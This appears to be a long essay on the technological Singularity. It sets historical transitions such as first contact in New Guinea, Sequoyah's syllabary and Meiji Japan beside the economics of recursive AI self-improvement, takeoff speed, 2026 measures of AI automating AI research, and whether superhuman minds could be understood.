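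The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, which Shalizi wrote with the political scientist Henry Farrell, suggests how people cope with systems too large for them. Nobody can keep track of millions of strangers, so institutions compress what those strangers do into simple summaries, such as prices. The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out in 1945 that a manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise can use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Farrell and Shalizi treat AI as a further stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution", an idea Farrell had applied to language models in Crooked Timber's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023). If that is right, the Singularity continued beyond 1918, the end date Shalizi gave it in 2010.

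Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same history. He found no true singularities, only rapid phase transitions that institutions could still govern. His examples include printing, the Black Death and nuclear weapons. He and Shalizi disagree mainly about the standard, since Shalizi looks at how much life changed and Makrehchi at whether institutions eventually absorbed the change. Makrehchi's standard is generous, since it counts the exchange of crops, animals and diseases that followed Columbus's voyage of 1492 as absorbed, though it killed most of the people then living in the Americas.

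### Too large for one mind

Damien Sullivan's post "Singularity: been there, done that", part of the 1998 debate between Finney and colleagues, came closer to describing something ungraspable. Sullivan had heard that no single person fully understood a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He concluded that firms and markets were already superintelligences of a kind, able to make things "our minds aren't big enough to grasp". A chief executive has an ordinary human consciousness but makes decisions based on more information processing than any human could do alone.

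By Boeing's count, a 747 has about six million parts, half of them fasteners. Spending one minute on each would take 100,000 hours, or fifty years of full-time work, so Sullivan is right that nobody could take in the whole aircraft. But engineers understand the parts and could explain any one of them to Twain. A dog's difficulty with calculus is different, because dividing the subject into smaller lessons doesn't help. This answer is weaker for software, where people may understand every component and still not know what the components will do together, though they can usually work out afterwards what went wrong.

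Mike Lorrey argued in the same debate that the Singularity is only the horizon of each person's vision. As people approach it, they become more intelligent and see further ahead, while still thinking of themselves as ordinary humans, so nobody ever reaches it. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar point to Vinge at the 1982 conference. He expected the transition to be smooth for anyone taking part, and he intended to take part. Vinge recalled this in an interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*.

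A horizon that recedes limits foresight but leaves nothing permanently beyond understanding. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see the Singularity as a horizon. But he thought the word suggested the technological horizons of the past, which the flexible human mind had been able to adapt to. He thought it also implied that the same person would arrive on the other side. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, which is hard to describe as the embryo moving further along.

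Lorrey was also sure that the civilisation of the internet was already "superhumanly incomprehensible" to some people alive in 1998, whom he called savages. This claim can be tested against history, but he offered no evidence from any of those people.

### First contact in New Guinea

In 1930 two Australian gold prospectors, Michael Leahy and Michael Dwyer, walked into the highlands of New Guinea. About a million people lived there. They used stone tools and had no writing, and most had never heard of the outside world. Fifty years later Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson interviewed people who remembered the prospectors' arrival and published the accounts in *First Contact* (1987).

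Many highlanders had taken the prospectors for the spirits of dead relatives, and they tested this belief. One man hid and watched where the prospectors relieved themselves. Others then inspected the spot and concluded from the smell that the prospectors were men, even if their skin was different. Women who slept with them concluded the same. The prospectors shot a pig to show what a rifle could do, and they later shot people.

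Highlanders took longer to understand what the strangers wanted. They treated seashells as wealth and gold as worthless, and the prospectors flew in so many shells to pay for food and labour that the shells lost much of their value. Within one lifetime, a highlander could go from first seeing metal to disputing coffee prices. Highlanders were winning seats in the territory's parliament by 1964, and some were growing coffee for export when Connolly and Anderson arrived.

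Understanding came much more slowly around Madang, on the north coast of New Guinea. In *Road Belong Cargo* (1964), the anthropologist Peter Lawrence described how people there believed, over some eighty years, that gods or ancestors made European goods. They saw ships unload the goods but never saw a factory, and colonial officials and missionaries had little interest in explaining how trade worked. Their beliefs were reasonable guesses from what they could see. The beliefs are poor evidence that people couldn't have understood where the goods came from, since hardly anyone had tried to teach them.

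These cases count against Lorrey's claim. Industrial society was baffling at first, but the same people later learned to live in it and argue about it. But they also lost control of their country until Papua New Guinea became independent in 1975, and the prospectors shot some of them dead before they could learn to understand the new society.

### Sequoyah's syllabary

Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith, knew that white people used writing, but he could neither speak nor read English, and nobody taught him how writing worked. According to Samuel Knapp, who interviewed him through interpreters in 1828, Sequoyah's companions had once debated whether the "talking leaf" was a gift to white people from the Great Spirit or their own invention. Most thought it was a gift, but Sequoyah insisted that white people had invented it.

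Sequoyah began work on a writing system for Cherokee in about 1809. At first he made a sign for each word, but there were too many words. Then he noticed that the same sounds recur in different words, and by 1821 he could write the language with 86 signs, nearly all for syllables. Ellen Cushman, in *The Cherokee Syllabary* (2011), argues that he worked from the structure of Cherokee rather than from the English alphabet. To persuade sceptics, he had his young daughter read out messages they had dictated to him while she was out of earshot. A Cherokee speaker could learn the signs in a few weeks, sometimes in days, and the Cherokee Nation started a newspaper in 1828.

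Sequoyah took about twelve years to reinvent writing, but learning his system took perhaps two weeks. MacIntyre's story of the wheel is about the difficulty of inventing something, and Vinge's is about the difficulty of explaining it. Sequoyah's case shows that something can be much harder to invent than to explain. He also had an advantage over the first people ever to write, because he knew that marks could represent speech. In the Lightspeed interview, Vinge said that knowing what can be done is the most important difference between modern people and those of 10,000 years ago.

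Sequoyah's neighbours suspected him of witchcraft while he worked on the Cherokee syllabary, and according to one tradition his wife burned his early drafts. Writing helped the Cherokee to petition and argue against losing their land, but understanding the new technology did not protect them from the people who already had it. The United States drove them west in 1838 and 1839, and several thousand out of about 16,000 died.

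### Japan after 1853

In July 1853, Matthew Perry anchored four American warships, two of them steamers, near Edo, now Tokyo. He came back the next year with gifts that included a quarter-size steam railway. Japanese scholars had been reading Dutch books for generations, so the technology was not a complete surprise. By 1852, the domain of Saga was casting iron cannon with a furnace it had built from a Dutch manual.

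Yukichi Fukuzawa, who had studied such books, visited San Francisco in 1860. In his autobiography he recalled that his hosts eagerly explained the telegraph to him and showed him a sugar refinery, though he already knew the principles. American society puzzled him instead. He asked what had become of George Washington's descendants, and was amazed that nobody much cared. In Europe two years later, he struggled to understand elections and how political opponents could eat at the same table. He grasped some of the harder matters only five or ten days after somebody explained them. He was a little slower than the Mark Twain of Vinge's example, but he was among the best-prepared people in Japan.

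People without his education had a harder time. Japanese had no settled words for many industrial products, so a railway became *tetsudō*, an "iron road". In 1856 the shogun's government founded an Institute for the Study of Barbarian Books to teach and translate Western works, and the Meiji government, which took power in 1868, greatly expanded this effort.

Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, tested whether countries needed technical knowledge written in their own language to absorb industrial technology. Countries and colonies with access to such knowledge shifted towards the industries that could use it, and others did not. Juhász and colleagues found that Japan began this shift only after its government had translated vast amounts of technical knowledge into Japanese. Japan then went from exporting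 mainly raw products to exporting manufactures in less than fifteen years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024). The timing is good evidence that translation mattered, but the government was also building railways and schools, and the effects are difficult to separate.

Vinge assumes a patient teacher in his comparison, and in Japan the teaching alone was a state project that lasted decades. Misunderstandings could be serious. In 1873 villagers rioted over a conscription notice that called military service a "blood tax", which some thought meant that officials would drain their blood. Others understood the new order well enough and had good reason to hate it. The samurai lost their stipends and their right to wear swords, and thousands of men died in the rebellion of 1877. But most adults in Japan in 1853 could have understood a factory, given enough time and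 a text they could read.

### Language

These people all had language, so a teacher could have talked to them. Language is the strongest candidate for a transition that nobody could have explained in advance, because explaining requires language.

In his essay on The Technium, Kelly called language "a singularity of sorts", and writing too, but he argued that nobody perceives such a shift from within it. He imagined cavemen around a fire 100,000 years ago, one of whom suddenly announces that they are talking, using words, and is asked whether he has been at the fermented grapes again. Kelly argued that this could never have happened, because people can see a new level of organisation only after they have reached it. He expected the next shift to be the same, with life looking ordinary for the next hundred years until people slowly noticed that they had been using new tools for some time.

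People seem to be able to notice a technological transition before it is complete. Sequoyah's companions noticed writing well before they could use it, and in 1829 the essayist Thomas Carlyle was already calling his time the Age of Machinery, though most of Britain's industrialisation was still to come. Language may be an exception, if it developed over hundreds of generations.

Even where Kelly is right, he has shown only that a transition felt smooth. Each generation could have understood its parents even if the first could not have understood the thousandth. However gradual the change was, someone at the beginning would have lacked the words to ask about it and could not have understood the answer.

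The strength of this objection depends on what the creatures without language lacked. In *A Man Without Words* (1991), Susan Schaller described teaching a deaf man of 27, whom she called Ildefonso, who had never learned any language. For days he only copied her signs. Then she stopped addressing him and acted out lessons with an imaginary pupil, and he suddenly realised that things have names. He pointed at one object after another, demanding the sign for each, and then wept. She could not have explained language to him, but she could show him what it was, because he had a modern human brain and lacked only a teacher.

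Language has also developed from very little within living memory. Deaf children in Nicaragua had mostly grown up apart until a school in Managua brought many of them together in the late 1970s. They built a sign language, and younger pupils made it richer. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported a test with picture stories in which one character is mistaken about something. Adults from the first group of pupils were worse than teenagers who had learned the later form at predicting what that character would do. Two years later, the adults had learned more signs for thinking and knowing, and they did better. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people can lack a concept because they lack the words for it, and still acquire it as adults.

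Our distant ancestors probably lacked the mental capacity for language as well as the words. If their brains could not support grammar, they could not have grasped language at all, however it was demonstrated. Nobody knows when that changed, and brains and language may well have developed together. Still, language comes closest to being an ungraspable transition, and it involved a change in the minds themselves, as we would expect from Vinge's comparison.

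### What nobody can be told

Ildefonso later told Schaller that he could no longer think the way he had before he learned to sign. The philosopher L. A. Paul examined this kind of barrier in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience epistemically transformative if having it is the only way to learn what it is like, as with tasting the tropical fruit durian. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what someone cares about most. Having a first child may be transformative in both ways, and so would becoming a vampire, her best-known example. In that example, friends who have become vampires recommend it, but their advice is hard to use because they now have a vampire's tastes.

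Paul concluded that ordinary decision theory fails in such cases. It tells people to multiply the value v of each possible outcome by its probability p and add up the results:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

A couple deciding whether to have a child can estimate how likely they are to lose sleep or run short of money. But according to Paul, they cannot assign a value to what being a parent will be like for them, because that value depends on an experience they haven't had and on preferences they don't yet have. She suggested that they could decide instead by asking whether they want to find out what it is like.

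One reply is that people can treat v like any other uncertain quantity and average over its possible values. Richard Pettigrew developed a theory of this kind in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). The reply is convincing for parenthood, because billions of parents can report how it went, and Fukuzawa could likewise ask Americans about industrial life. It is less convincing for the first people to take up farming, who had nobody to ask.

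By Paul's standard, most large transitions were unimaginable to the people before them. Twain could have learned everything about the internet and still not known what it is like to have grown up with it. But parenthood is unimaginable in the same way, and people have always been able to predict a good deal about it, so a Singularity could easily meet this standard and still be partly predictable. Earlier ways of life can be unimaginable too, since few city dwellers can imagine what it was like to live by foraging.

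Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* says that a world with trillions of AI scientists might feel natural to people who live through the changes day by day, though its author goes "mindblind" trying to picture it from today. Sullivan pointed out in 1998 that such a barrier to imagination need not show up in growth figures. If people dissolved into what he called an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities", novelists could no longer imagine stories about them, but an economist might record only a modest rise in national income.

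## How machine intelligence could accelerate its own improvement

Farming, writing and industry greatly changed what people could do, but later inventors still had much the same brains. Vinge expected the Singularity to be different because machines would design better machines, which would design better ones still, and each advance would speed up the next more than ever before. This loop is the main reason to think that a Singularity would be more than another switch to a faster growth rate. Its speed would depend on how much each improvement helps with the next, which economists have only recently begun to measure.

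### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described the loop in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

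Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but that its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. AI has since advanced considerably without much of that understanding. Developers train today's systems on large amounts of data, and Clark describes the result as "more grown than made".

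Good's third step seems sound. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a machine far better than people at design should be able to improve on it, unless no better design exists. The fourth step needs an extra assumption about the size of the improvements. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one 5 per cent better than itself, which designs one 2.5 per cent better, and so on forever. Every machine designs a better one, but none is as much as 22 per cent better than the first.

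*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of this reply to Good. An explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the loop depends on something the machines can't supply.

### Four years to infinity

Good gave no timetable for the explosion itself. Yudkowsky supplied one in an online essay, which Hanson quoted in the 1998 debate between Finney and colleagues. It begins with human engineers doubling the speed of computers every two years. Computers as capable as people then take over the design work, and they also need two years for the first doubling. After that they think twice as fast, so their next two years' worth of thinking takes one year by the calendar. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

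2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

This is hyperbolic growth, with infinitely many doublings in four years.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, and that it was "not a technical argument in favor of it". He called the scenario implausible because nothing guarantees that each doubling will take the same amount of thinking, or that AI systems will have exactly the same abilities as human engineers. But he also thought it was pessimistic, because it counted only faster thinking, not better thinking. He believed that with as much computing power as a human brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a machine with greater-than-human scientific abilities within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

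Sullivan pointed out that a loop of this kind was already running. Engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted that they could have designed the chips of 1998 without the earlier ones. Yet the time per doubling had stayed about the same. He expected computers to take over more of the thinking, but saw no reason why the result should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

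His example is a problem for loose definitions of the Singularity. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, and reports that leading AI developers think it has arrived. By that definition, the Singularity arrived decades ago, when engineers first used computers to design chips.

In the same debate, Finney suggested that computers would come to supply nearly all the world's thinking. Hanson answered that even if total computing power is what matters, and it keeps growing at its present rate once it dominates the economy, the economy might double about every two years. That would be a phase change like the arrival of farming or industry. An intelligence explosion would also require computers to keep shortening the time computing power takes to double.

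### What could slow the loop

Hanson's main objection was that engineers make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so each extra year of education eventually adds less. Similarly, a machine that makes itself 1 per cent smarter may find the next 1 per cent harder. Computers had made chip designers much more productive for decades, but Moore's law hadn't sped up, because the design problems had become harder too. Hanson also doubted that doubling the number of people in hardware research would halve the doubling time, and he asked the mailing list whether anyone had figures.

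Twenty-two years later, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Hanson was right that the number of engineers had risen enormously while the doubling time had not shrunk.

However, these figures would slow Yudkowsky's loop only modestly. Chips doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more research effort than the one before. In his illustration, each doubling in speed also doubles the research the machines can do. Research effort would then grow much faster than the difficulty of the problems, and the four years would lengthen to about four years and eight months. This calculation assumes that twice the effort produces results twice as fast, which Hanson doubted,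 and that the machines can do all the work, including testing new chips and building the factories that make them.

Max More objected to that second assumption. In 1998 he accepted that people would probably build machines as intelligent as themselves, and that those machines would be easy to speed up. But he argued that a very fast mind would still have to conduct experiments and wait for the results, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He thought a few such minds would hardly change the world, and that millions working together would bring impressively fast improvement without a sudden break, which he described as "a Surge, not a Singularity".

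A short delay is enough to remove the infinity from Yudkowsky's series. Suppose that each doubling takes 23 months of thinking at first and one month of waiting for an experiment. Faster computers shorten the thinking but not the waiting, so the doublings take 24 months, 12.5, 6.75 and so on, approaching one month but never going below it. After four years the computers are about 16 times as fast instead of infinitely fast, and after five years they are about 16,000 times as fast. By then the loop has switched their growth from one nearly steady exponential rate to another, with speed doubling about every month instead of every 24 months.

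The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) generalises this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time needed to go once around the loop the "generation time", and argues that growth can't become singular unless this time rapidly approaches zero. A finite-time singularity is therefore impossible if any step has a fixed minimum duration, although that minimum could be short enough to make little difference to anyone living through the change.

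Kelly questioned whether the loop could start. In his essay on The Technium, he divided minds into three types. A Type 1 mind can imagine another kind of intelligence but can't make one. A Type 2 mind can make a copy of itself but nothing substantially smarter. A Type 3 mind can make a smarter mind that can then make one smarter still. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant, but it can't build a mind better than its own. People assume they are Type 3, but Kelly thinks they might be Type 1.

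His distinction is useful because Good's argument requires Type 3 minds, but copying alone could accelerate progress a good deal. If an AI system can do a researcher's job, a company can run thousands of copies of it, and those copies can look for ways to run still more copies on the same chips. This loop adds researchers without making any of them smarter than the original, and it slows only when ideas for saving computing power become too hard to find.

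### The condition for an explosion

Economists can combine several of these objections in one equation:

dA/dt = A^φ · L^λ

Here A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and L is the amount of research labour, by people or machines. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress increases with more researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.

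The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0, they add the same absolute amount every year, so the growth rate falls. If φ is negative, even the absolute amount falls.

When people do the research, L depends mainly on how many of them employers can hire. When AI systems do it, L may grow in proportion to A, because software that needs half as much computing power lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing L with A in the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

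growth rate ∝ A^(φ + λ − 1)

- If φ + λ is less than 1, the growth rate falls as technology improves, and the loop fizzles out.
- If φ + λ equals 1, the growth rate stays constant, which means exponential growth.
- If φ + λ is greater than 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

In Yudkowsky's illustration, both exponents are 1, so their sum is 2. Bloom's figures for chips imply φ is about 0.8 if λ is 1, which makes the sum 1.8. The growth rate can therefore rise without limit even when φ is below 1, so harder problems alone don't rule out an explosion.

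Researchers find it hard to estimate the two exponents separately, but they can estimate the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. As long as φ is below 1, this ratio is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is. The ratio for chips is about 5.

Estimates for AI software are lower and much less certain. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same time.

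Cunningham and colleagues used a ratio of 1, which is on the boundary. They assumed that the efficiency of AI algorithms and research effort both triple every year. Tripling efficiency means that developers need a third as much computing power to reach the same result. Research effort includes people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers.

### Chips for experiments

More's fast minds would have to wait for experiments, and AI research requires many of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. If AI systems added a million researchers but no chips, most of those researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

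How much a shortage of computing power would slow AI's self-improvement depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. A clever researcher may learn from one small test what a less clever one learns from ten large ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu compared how much AI companies spent on staff and on computing as the relative price of the two changed. In one version of their model, labour and computing substitute for each other easily, which favours an explosion. In another, which allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, they hardly substitute at all, which counts against one. The data don't show which version is right.

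Better algorithms may also depend on larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones. Part of what looks like progress in software may therefore come from having more chips. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, a better algorithm is useless until developers have enough computing power to exploit it, so progress would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation, that researchers may not have looked for algorithms that work well on small computers because they expected ever larger ones.

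The loop could also run for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half of the computing power. If AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient but can't improve the other, training overall becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and consider it likely, because AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than at others. They expect AI to help most with tasks that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with designing a new kind of model.

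In a slower feedback loop, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make better AI. This could ease the shortage of computing power, but companies need time to build data centres and power stations. Local opposition can further delay or stop these projects. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Hard and soft takeoff

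These delays affect how long a passage through the Singularity would take. In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) said that a soft takeoff, over years, might be so gradual that people would disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He compared a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it would probably be beyond any rational planning.

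Vinge found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, but in 1998 he had ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, while calling such rankings foolish. His second most likely outcome was that there would be no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage software of the necessary complexity. By 2005 he hoped people could steer towards a soft takeoff by using computers to increase their own intelligence, which might let human researchers keep up with events for longer.

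For computers to become a thousand times more capable in 100 hours, their abilities would have to double about every ten hours. Developers now spend weeks or months training a new frontier model, so doublings that required new training runs would take far too long. A machine might find a way to improve itself without retraining, and more efficient algorithms would shorten training. But with the methods of 2026, a takeoff within days seems much less likely than one that takes months or years.

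A soft takeoff could easily look like a phase change while it was happening. If φ + λ is 1.1 and the first doubling of AI capability takes a year, each later doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after 15 years. But the fourth doubling still takes almost ten months. Given the usual measurement errors, an observer might reasonably conclude after three or four years that AI had moved to a new, steady growth rate. METR's figures for task length are ambiguous in the same way.

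People could also make the opposite mistake. If they saw the doubling time shrink from two years to one and then to six months, they might expect growth to become infinite, but the delay in More's objection can make an accelerating loop level off at a new constant rate. They could not tell from the curve which process was under way until the doubling time either stopped shrinking or became very short.

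An intelligence explosion might not produce a phase change in the economy at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad abilities, which raise economic output. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could become extremely good at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while making slow progress in messier kinds of work. National income might then grow at an ordinary rate while AI software improved explosively.

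### How much AI research AI was doing in 2026

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads". According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, AI systems did 26 per cent of this work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Anthropic reported the figures itself and used its own models to rate the work. Despite this increase, it has found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

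The two findings are consistent. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.3 times as fast. AI would have to take over half of the work to double the pace, 90 per cent to make it ten times as fast, and 99 per cent to make it a hundred times as fast. The calculation is crude because AI takes time too, and people can move to the tasks that remain. But it shows that if AI eventually takes over nearly everything, a steady rise in automation can have little effect for a long time and a very large effect near the end.

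AI companies have published several other measures, most of which Cunningham and colleagues have collected:

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times as many | Anthropic |
| Engineers' estimate of how much Claude Mythos Preview multiplied their output | About 4 times | Anthropic, from a staff survey |
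| Claude's choices in AI research compared with people's, April 2026 | Better in 64% of cases, up from 50% for models from 2025 | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing used to run AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Research tasks that would take staff days | AI completes them routinely | OpenAI |
| Technical workers' estimate of their gain in productivity from AI | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, from a survey |

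METR's survey is the only source here that isn't a company reporting on its own systems, but it relies on workers' estimates of their own work, which can be badly wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, though the programmers believed they had worked faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but eight times as much code still doesn't mean eight times as much progress. The upward trend is more convincing than any individual figure.

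Clark says that when he returned to Anthropic in February 2026 after several months of leave, some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and instead managed and checked what Claude wrote. In one experiment, a single person set the initial directions for nine AI agents, which then did the research. Clark says that "often it is the humans that are slowing them down". This human bottleneck is an example of More's objection, although Clark and his colleagues are looking for ways to remove the bottleneck. He expects AI systems to be able to design their own successors by December 2028. If he is right, they will have reached Good's third step, and the fourth will still depend on how quickly each successor can improve on the last.

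On 28 September 2026, Clark joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others in warning governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. In their paper, published by the research organisation GovAI, they argue that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. They think preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. Years of progress might then take months or less.

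The group did not claim this was certain. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that they named hardware limits, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns as things that could slow or prevent an explosion. Those who work for AI companies signed in a personal capacity. They have an interest in appearing to build something powerful, but they were also asking governments for a way to slow or stop their employers' research.

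Thirteen days earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had published a rough calculation and concluded that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. The calculation measures AI capability in points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. If algorithms become three times as efficient, the best models gain about 7 points. With a research ratio of 1, those 7 points must also triple the research effort for the next threefold improvement to take the same time, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point.

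To estimate how much each point adds to research effort, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. That gain came after models had improved by about 16 points, so each point adds about 9 per cent, compounded. The 7 points therefore multiply research effort by less than two, but the loop requires a threefold increase.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have added more than the earlier ones. The result also depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and one estimate the researchers cite is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is correct and the other numbers stay the same, each point needs to add only about 7 per cent, and the loop is already strong enough. If it is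 correct but AI has only doubled engineers' output, the top of METR's range, each point adds about 4 per cent, and the loop is again too weak.

Better data could narrow this range. AI companies know how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI models for research, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the last of these.

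## Whether minds beyond ours would be unknowable

Better figures from AI companies could show how soon minds greater than ours might arrive, but not whether people could understand them. Vinge doubted that people could. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson describes inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did so in 1998, and they objected most often to the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Vinge recalled that in earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person.

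### Vinge's strong claim and his mild one

The strong form of Vinge's claim is that superhuman minds would be to people as people are to goldfish. A goldfish can learn to expect food when a hand appears above the tank, but it could never learn what a pet shop is. This claim is mainly that people could not grasp a superhuman world, though "unknowable" suggests that they could not foresee it either. The mild form is that progress in such a world would be "qualitatively different (and less knowable) than in the past", which means only that people would understand less than they are used to.

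The strong claim depends on a distinction Vinge made in his 1993 essay. He called a mind like ours that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". He asked readers to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly. A prisoner could spend a year planning an escape while about 32 seconds passed for the captors, but they could understand the plan once somebody explained it. "Strong superhumanity" would involve a better kind of mind. Vinge found it hard to say what that would be like, but he expected such minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He thought many speculations about superintelligence described only the weak kind.

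By 1998 Vinge considered the mild claim "still very credible", and his intuition still supported the strong one. But he admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, who held that any creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels in a general way, if slowly. Vinge gave several reasons for his intuition, but acknowledged that some assumed superhuman minds would resemble distributed computer systems, in which many machines share the work.

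Hanson replied that he was mostly satisfied and found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable." That claim is easy to accept partly because it doesn't specify how much less people would understand. Hanson then turned to the timing. He said most thoughtful people would agree that we can hardly picture what our descendants might become in a billion years, whereas Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

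Vinge returned to a stronger claim in the 2008 interview that Orban published. He said he was "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, and that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

### What insects can predict about people

In a debate with colleagues, Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list, objected to a similar comparison, in which people would understand posthumans no better than insects understand people. He argued that insects probably don't understand anything, so saying they don't understand us means little. To make the comparison fair, he replaced understanding with insects' instincts, which amount to a rough model of the world that leads them to flowers and away from predators. He asked whether this model still works when insects have to deal with people.

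Even crude predictions about a more complex mind are often useful. A butterfly flees from any large animal, including a person, and some people are trying to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive around people while predicting only a tiny part of human behaviour. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman thought.

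His examples are all of insects that coped, but the Rocky Mountain locust did not. It crossed the American plains in huge swarms in the 1870s and was extinct by the early twentieth century. The usual explanation is that settlers ploughed and irrigated the river valleys where it laid its eggs. Its instincts had helped it survive birds and bad weather, but nothing in them corresponded to a decision to farm a valley. Mayflies have a similar but smaller problem. They find water by the way it polarises light, and asphalt polarises light in much the same way, so they sometimes lay their eggs on roads.

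Insects also had many generations to acquire their instincts, as individuals with worse ones died. People can learn much faster, but they might have only one chance to learn how a superhuman mind behaves.

Finney showed that people can predict some of what a mind will do even if they cannot understand it. He accepted that the mental life of posthumans might be far beyond anything we can imagine. The locust example suggests a less comfortable possibility, that people might predict a superhuman mind's everyday behaviour well but fail to foresee the one decision that mattered to them.

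### Predicting a mind from its goals

Bostrom thought people could predict superhuman minds much better than insects can predict people, because people would build the first such minds and could influence what they want. A superintelligence with very advanced technology could arrange the world to suit its values, so anyone who knew those values would know a good deal about the future. He expected the number of plausible values to be fairly small. A superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build such a mind.

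If several superintelligences competed, he expected ordinary economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. For example, an agent that wastes its resources tends to lose to one that doesn't. He was also fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

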